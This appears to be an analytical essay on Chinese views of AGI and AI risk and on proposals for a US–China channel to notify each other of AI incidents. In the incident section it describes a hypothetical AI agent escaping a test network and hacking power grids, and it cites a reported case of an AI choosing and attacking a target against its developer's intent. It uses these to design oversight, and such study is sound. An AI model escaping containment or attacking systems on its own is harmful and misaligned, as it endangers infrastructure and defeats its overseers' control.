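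Hannas and Chang are right that the term can mean AGI, and the origin they give for it is evidence against Elmgren's translation. But the meanings of words change, and CSET's own usage is inconsistent. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* gives "General Purpose AI" as the English for 通用人工智能. So does CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, a translated article about the head of the Beijing institute, who wants to model human cognition and is clearly an AGI researcher. The English label is therefore weak evidence of what a particular author wanted, which is better judged from what that author asked for. The 2017 plan mostly called for better theory, more industry and wider use.

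Context sometimes settles which meaning is intended. Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), an article in the Chinese military's official newspaper, gives the Chinese term once and then switches to the English letters "AGI". The editor's note defines this as intelligence on a par with humans, and Rong and Hu, who both teach at China's National Defense University, ask whether people could control it. Senior military thinkers had therefore clearly considered AGI in the strong sense by January 2025. But this was an opinion article, not a state program, and the English translator found no visible follow-up. The translator also thinks that Johnson never properly dealt with the ambiguity, and that much of his evidence fits "general-purpose AI" better.

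### The five-year plan of 2026

In March 2026 the term appeared in China's 15th Five-Year Plan, in a sentence that encourages work on multimodal systems, agents, robotics and swarm intelligence and ends with a call to "explore development paths" for 通用人工智能. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That is true only if the phrase in the 2017 plan doesn't count as a mention of AGI, which fits Elmgren's view of that document.

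The new wording is stronger, since it treats 通用人工智能 as something to pursue in its own right. General-purpose models were also commonplace by 2026 and Chinese companies already sold them, so it would be odd for the plan to explore paths toward them. "AGI" therefore seems the more natural reading this time. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion adds that five-year plans usually feed into the criteria for promoting provincial leaders, which gives officials a reason to spend money on what the plans mention.

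But the clause gives no deadline or measure of success, and it takes up less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages. It doesn't show how much Beijing will spend or how human-like a system it has in mind. It also can't show what the State Council meant nine years earlier, so Elmgren could be right about 2017 even if China is pursuing AGI now.

A Chinese company can aim for AGI even if the government mainly wants better factories. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports that experts have become less sure that China isn't pursuing AGI, partly because of leaked comments by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, about his devotion to building it. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Xi Jinping sees AI as enabling a huge number of industries.

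### Three scientists on AI risk

Elmgren's other early essay, Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, covers Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. He chose them because they are among the most vocal Chinese scientists on safety but have had less Western coverage than some others. They also represent different parts of Chinese AI. Huang chairs BAAI in Beijing and teaches at Peking University, Zhou directs Shanghai AI Lab, and Zhang is at Tsinghua, where he helped found one of China's first AI groups in 1978. Elmgren thinks such scientists are worth reading because experts help shape China's AI policy and the party leadership doesn't dictate all of it.

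Huang has written about the subject the longest. In 2015 he argued that nothing fundamental prevents a machine "superbrain" from matching or surpassing the human brain. He was hopeful about it, though he admitted it might bring "angels or devils". In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper on the risks of AGI, which they attributed to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". Elmgren considers the paper one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of AGI and notes that its categories roughly match earlier Western ones.

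Elmgren also finds the paper confused. It recommends basing AGI on meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, partly because this would make AGI easier to interpret. Elmgren replies that a mechanism this abstract could well be harder to interpret, and that researchers are far from understanding any significant mechanism in current systems. The paper also uses "consciousness" in two ways. In one section it is a human-like quality that AGI should develop, apparently the ability to learn efficiently from few examples. Elsewhere it is what makes an AI evade human control. The paper also calls it feasible to instill human values through evolutionary algorithms, but a paragraph later it calls this extremely difficult and concludes that only a simulation of an entire human brain would work. A smooth English translation might hide these problems, but it couldn't fix them.

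Huang signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. In a mid-2025 interview, he claimed that the letter was why OpenAI still hadn't released GPT-5. Elmgren finds this implausible. OpenAI had released several major models in the meantime, including o1, its first reasoning model, and there were many signs that it was holding back the GPT-5 name for fear that a modest improvement would disappoint people. A six-month pause would also have ended in 2023. Huang also said in the interview that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, meaning faster work on defenses rather than slower work on AI. Elmgren points out that Huang's own institute, BAAI, has not produced much safety research.

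Zhou came to the topic later, but his lab has done much more work on it. Under his "AI-45° Law", safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. The paper that proposes it also sets out a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI", loosely based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. On the bottom rung, training makes a model behave approximately as intended. On the middle rung, people can intervene to correct it. On the top, the model reflects on its own actions and values.

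Elmgren sees sensible ideas here but doubts that the techniques are on the right rungs. Machine unlearning, which removes unwanted knowledge or behavior, is at the bottom, while training on human feedback is in the middle, even though both often work by adjusting a model to avoid certain outputs. Other entries, such as "scalable oversight" (supervising systems too capable for people to check directly), are research goals rather than working methods. Elmgren concludes that the ladder points to research areas that could help but isn't a detailed plan. He has a similar complaint about Zhou's more recent call to "make safe AI" instead of making AI safe afterwards. The main model from this effort, SafeWork-R1, seems to have gone through much the same training as any other leading model.

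Zhang worries about the systems that already exist. He divides AI into three generations. Rule-based programs were rigid, today's data-driven systems are unreliable and hard to explain, and a third generation should combine the strengths of both. In 2022 he said people had expected to lose control of machines only once the machines were about as intelligent as humans, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. He was concerned about deepfake fraud but at the time dismissed the danger that people would use AI to create weapons. He distinguishes *lànyòng*, deliberate abuse, which calls for laws, from *wùyòng*, accidental misuse, which calls for testing and supervision. Both words can be translated as "misuse" in English, which loses the distinction.

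Zhang has also warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness". Elmgren takes this to mean a combination of long-term goals, awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan, which would let an AI act independently. He doesn't think Zhang is referring to whether machines have feelings. Elmgren's interpretation is a reasonable guess, but it makes Zhang sound closer to Western safety researchers than his own words do.

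### Do they mean it?

Most of Elmgren's sources on AI safety in China are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms. Many are speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. He offers this as an answer to Americans who suspect that Chinese talk of AI safety is meant to lull foreigners, or that there is hardly any such talk. Thomas Mahnken, of the think tank CSBA, told a congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about the risks in China. Elmgren argues that a campaign to fool foreigners this way would be remarkably incompetent, and would mainly make the Chinese public more worried about AI.

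This is a good argument that deceiving foreigners was not the main purpose, though not a conclusive one. Chinese officials know that American analysts read Chinese sources, and Zhang gave his 2022 speech in Wuzhen at an internet conference that also hosts foreign guests. But anyone who wanted to reassure Washington would hardly rely on somebody there finding and translating a lecture.

The argument doesn't show that the scientists believe what they say, and Elmgren doesn't claim it does. He concedes that prudent people in China avoid contradicting the party and that prominent figures sometimes repeat messages they were told to promote. He thinks experts have real freedom only until the leadership settles its view. That freedom may be shrinking. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a harsher tone in Xi's July speech to scientists, and according to ChinaTalk's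 *China's Mythos Moment*, he raised technical AI safety again at that month's World AI Conference. A scientist who warns about AI now may just be agreeing with Xi. The older statements, especially Huang's from 2015, are better evidence of what people think.

Elmgren also finds it plausible that some experts talk about safety to look like members of a farsighted global elite. He thinks this is more likely when their interest is recent and has little substance. Zhou's interest is recent, but his lab does some of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities. Huang's interest goes back further, but his institute does less safety research. Zhang has warned about AI for years, but he is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, and Elmgren notes that this gives him a reason to stress the risks.

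Elmgren picked these three partly because they are outspoken. Their public discussion of the risks is enough to answer Mahnken, because even a few prominent scientists amount to a conversation, but it is weak evidence of what most Chinese researchers think. One reader commented that the thinking seemed "narrow and shallow" for such senior people, then looked at CSET's map of scientific research and found only eight clusters of AI safety papers in which China's share was above 10 percent. Most covered topics such as explaining a model's decisions or protecting it from manipulated inputs, which are closer to Zhang's concerns about current systems than to Huang's superbrain.

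## Proposals for US–China communication on AI incidents

In April 2026 Elmgren made his first trip to China in eight years, where he could discuss AI risk with Chinese experts in person. He went with Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology and Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network. Kelly is a retired FBI agent who served twice on the National Security Council staff, and Beall was the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. None of them represented the US government. In unofficial dialogues like this one, researchers and former officials try out ideas that governments may later adopt.

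The three described their trip in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), a joint blog post published on May 13. They arrived in Shanghai on April 22 and left Beijing on April 28. They spoke at the Shanghai Forum at Fudan University and at the China and Globalization Forum in Beijing, and held side meetings with researchers, officials and people from industry, whom they did not name.

They discussed loss of control, the danger that AI systems become too autonomous and capable for people to reliably oversee and correct. Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Elmgren discussed technical ways to govern AI systems, including several layers of monitoring, research into how models work internally, and using AI to help supervise other AI. Kelly presented a method from intelligence work in which analysts look for early signs of a crisis so they can act before it arrives.

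The post has much less about what the Chinese participants said. The authors write that they listened carefully and found a basis for "structured dialogue" that would serve both countries, but they report no specific Chinese views or disagreements. Such discretion is normal after private meetings, but it means readers have to take the conclusion on trust. Chinese experts who choose to meet Americans at such forums are also probably more interested in dialogue than most of their colleagues.

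### The official talks of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing the week the blog post came out. Afterwards, Elmgren and Koh recount, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two governments would establish an official AI dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminal groups. The news site Semafor reported that even supporters of such talks were wary of trusting China, and that some critics thought the talks could backfire. President Biden and Xi had already endorsed an AI dialogue in November 2023, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

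On September 20, Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, and the American side proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks did not cover export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

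It accepted within the week. On September 25, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which differ slightly. The American statement schedules the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese one "in" November. The Chinese statement also uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI", although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence".

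Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the difference may not matter. But most people in the field reserve the word for systems far more capable than humans. An official who read it that way might think the channel did not cover an accident with an ordinary AI agent.

The day after the agreement was announced, however, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he would rather not integrate its AI work with China's, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

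On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

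Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails, but that is weak evidence that the leaders settled anything specific. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two leaders had also planned a fourth meeting in the United States before the end of the year.

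### The first version

Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, a colleague at IAPS, published their provisional recommendations between the May summit and the September talks. They proposed a dedicated channel for urgent AI incidents, much like the one the governments later agreed to create. Their proposal may not have influenced the agreement, since Bessent was already talking about a protocol in May.

The United States and China already have a leaders' hotline and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. Elmgren and Koh think neither is suited to AI incidents. A call on the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice, and an automated cyberattack could do most of its damage in that time. The people on the line may not know enough about AI to judge what a technical report means. The two governments also have no shared definition of an AI incident and no agreed procedure for handling one.

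They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Their examples include a malfunctioning autonomous system and a group stealing a leading model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and spreading them worldwide. A gradual decline in a model's performance would not count, because it calls for steady repair rather than an emergency message.

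The channel would be voluntary and carry only factual, technical information. The governments would not use it to assign blame or exchange intelligence, and they would handle clearly hostile state acts elsewhere. Elmgren and Koh prefer the word "notification" to "reporting", which sounds like a regulatory duty.

They suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AISI. The State Department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges notifications about nuclear weapons, and CAISI has agreements to test models from the major US developers before release. On the Chinese side, they suggest the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI models.

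The choice of the Cyberspace Administration is notable because Elmgren and Guest had advised caution about it in 2024. A short warning about a runaway system is less likely than joint research to help the agency's censors, and the agency has the authority to act on a warning. CnAISDA could perhaps send experts to routine meetings, but it had no dedicated staff in 2025 and could hardly have handled an emergency.

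Elmgren and Koh worried that China might demand concessions in return for taking part, as it had with earlier channels. They thought the best protection was for both governments to feel roughly equally threatened, and they saw signs of this. Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model seemed to have made the Trump administration more concerned about frontier AI. China's 2025 emergency response plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi had singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern. However, shared concern about AI would not necessarily stop either government from using a channel to seek concessions.

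### The AI Risk and Incident Dialogue

Elmgren and Sarah Godek give a fuller version in an IAPS report, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They write that officials from the two countries will meet "this month", so the report probably dates from September 2026. They propose a standing body, the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue (AIRID), through which officials would agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents. Officials would also routinely exchange information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules. They would set up procedures for notifying each other when something went wrong, and meet after an incident to review it.

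A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups, and the two governments would introduce the structure in phases. Each side would appoint representatives to lead it, as in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a series of high-level US–China meetings during the Obama administration. Each subgroup would have its own lead agencies and organizations. The subgroups would include technical officials, people from industry, and cybersecurity representatives from military and civilian bodies.

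This proposal is broader than the Logogram one and gives the military a larger role. Elmgren and Koh wanted civilian agencies to host the channel because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. Godek and Elmgren include the military in the cybersecurity work and want existing defense channels to handle military AI in the physical world. An example of such a case had appeared earlier in Lawfare, a site on national security law: an American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that the system's behavior is unintended. It would be hard to leave the armed forces out of that conversation, but including them means that a dispute over Taiwan could interrupt part of the AI dialogue too.

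The main model for the AIRID is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss the safety of encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. It has working groups and an annual session. The two militaries still hold these meetings, most recently in Hawaii from November 18 to 20, 2025, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025).

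The MMCA has lasted partly because it does not try to settle territorial claims in the South China Sea. VOV World's *US, China resume negotiations on operational safety* reports that when one round of talks resumed after a long break, the head of the American delegation said US forces would keep operating wherever international law allowed. He could restate this position and still discuss how to avoid a collision. The AIRID would similarly let US and Chinese officials discuss AI accidents while their countries kept competing in AI.

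The comparison with naval incidents is weaker for notification. Naval officers on both sides can usually see the other's ship, and they know roughly what a near-collision is. An AI incident may begin inside a private company, and the government may not hear about it for days. The two sides would also have to reveal something about their own systems to explain what went wrong, which they may not want to do while their companies compete.

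### How an incident might go

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that can carry out cyberattacks. The agent escapes the test network and starts breaking into the control systems of electricity companies in several countries, including China. Part of this scenario has a precedent in the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident, which IAPS describes as the first known case in which an AI system, against its developer's intentions, chose a target and carried out an attack from start to finish.

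If the AIRID already existed, the two governments would have agreed beforehand that an attack on a power grid counts as an incident. The company would tell CAISI, whose staff would work out what the agent was doing. The State Department would send a notice to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, and technical staff at the Cyberspace Administration would read it. The notice might give the time the agent escaped, the weaknesses it exploited, the addresses it used and whether the company had stopped it. Chinese electricity companies could then block the agent, and Chinese officials could send back what they had seen on their own networks. Some weeks later, the two sides would discuss whether the warning came fast enough and whether it had left out anything useful.

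The first step, in which the company tells CAISI about the incident, is the weakest. Elmgren and Koh admit that both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped, so the company might report late or not at all, and officials can't use the channel to warn the other country about an incident they don't know about. Elmgren and Koh reasonably favor starting on the channel anyway, because building it will take time and AI risks are growing quickly.

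The channel excludes clearly hostile acts, but in the first hours nobody in Beijing would know whether this was one. Chinese officials might suspect that the American story about an escaped agent was a cover for a deliberate attack. A notice could not prove otherwise, but it would be more convincing if it arrived before China had traced the attack to American servers, and if the same officials had already exchanged honest reports about smaller failures. This is probably the best reason to have routine meetings as well as an emergency line.

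After the governments agreed on a notification mechanism, IAPS published a memo called "Operationalizing U.S.-China AI Incident Notification". Its summary on the IAPS website lists no authors, so it is unclear whether Elmgren contributed. The memo covers some of the details that the governments had left open. It recommends a standard text template for serious incidents, describes who should receive the notices and gives examples of when to use the channel.

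### Larger and smaller ambitions

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, from July 2026, discusses two more ambitious proposals. Former Biden administration official Chris McGuire wanted agreements that would put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities, which the article considers too much like arms control. Industry analyst Paul Triolo wanted a crisis mechanism with "red lines" on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft, which the article considers more than the next phase of talks could deliver. In the earlier *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) had likewise wanted the two governments to build a common understanding before negotiating specific outcomes.

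The September agreement suggests that this was slightly too pessimistic, since the governments accepted an incident channel only two months later. But they announced no red lines, and Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices is close to what Brookings had in mind. The AIRID's routine meetings leave room for this kind of exchange. The main disagreement is over whether to build the emergency procedure now or wait until the two sides know each other better. Waiting risks a serious incident happening before the procedure exists, and a voluntary notice requires much less trust than a red line.

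The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, would go further than the AIRID and have the governments discuss the pace of AI development. A channel for accidents would not slow the work that causes them, so anyone who thinks speed is the main danger will find Elmgren's proposal too limited. But it is easier to get governments to agree to it. Trump agreed to an incident channel and, a day later, refused to slow AI development.

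*A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an Asia Society briefing from June 2026, argues that neither government has institutions that combine the ability to test models with national security authority, knowledge of industrial policy and diplomatic coordination. Elmgren and Koh partly concede this by pairing a foreign ministry with a technical agency on each side. Pairing them supplies the missing skills but adds a handover, which would slow the response in an emergency. The actual talks also had different leaders from the ones they proposed. Treasury Secretary Bessent negotiated with a Chinese vice-premier alongside talks on trade. If the Treasury keeps control of the channel, somebody will have to connect it to people who understand the models.

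The groundwork has drawn some Chinese interest. CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University, published an article suggesting that the dialogue use the categories in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment by experts from many countries. The report's categories are misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two fit Elmgren and Koh's definition of an incident well. Systemic risks, such as widespread job losses, mostly develop too slowly for an alert, so the AIRID would have to discuss them in its routine exchanges.

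### Would anyone answer?

China has a record of not answering American calls during crises. Elmgren and Koh cite calls on the leaders' hotline that went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. They also note that China left the Defense Telephone Link unused during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

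Godek and Elmgren argue that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if they meet regularly, keep the scope narrow and both get something out of it. They want officials to build the channel before a crisis rather than improvise one. Kelly and two colleagues at his institute similarly emphasize regular contact in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), whose full title adds that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking".

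The MMCA only partly supports this answer. It had existed for three years when the planes collided off Hainan, yet no one answered the phone. The dialogue was also regular, narrow and useful to both militaries, but its working group did not meet between December 2021 and April 2024. The South China Morning Post describes the agreement as suspended in 2022. The MMCA is good evidence that a dialogue can recover from a political dispute, but not that it will work during one.

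A text-based channel, as in the IAPS memo, might work better than a telephone. In 1999 and 2001 China considered itself the injured party, and taking the call could have looked like accepting an American explanation. An official can read a written warning and pass it to the engineers who need it without replying or appearing to forgive the United States. China would also have its own interest in reading the warning if the agent were still active in its power grid.

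The channel would be most reliable when neither government felt wronged, for instance if criminals stole a model and used it against both countries. It would be least reliable if one country's AI system had already done serious harm in the other and the harmed country suspected an attack. Routine meetings could reduce that suspicion, but either government could still cancel them in protest.
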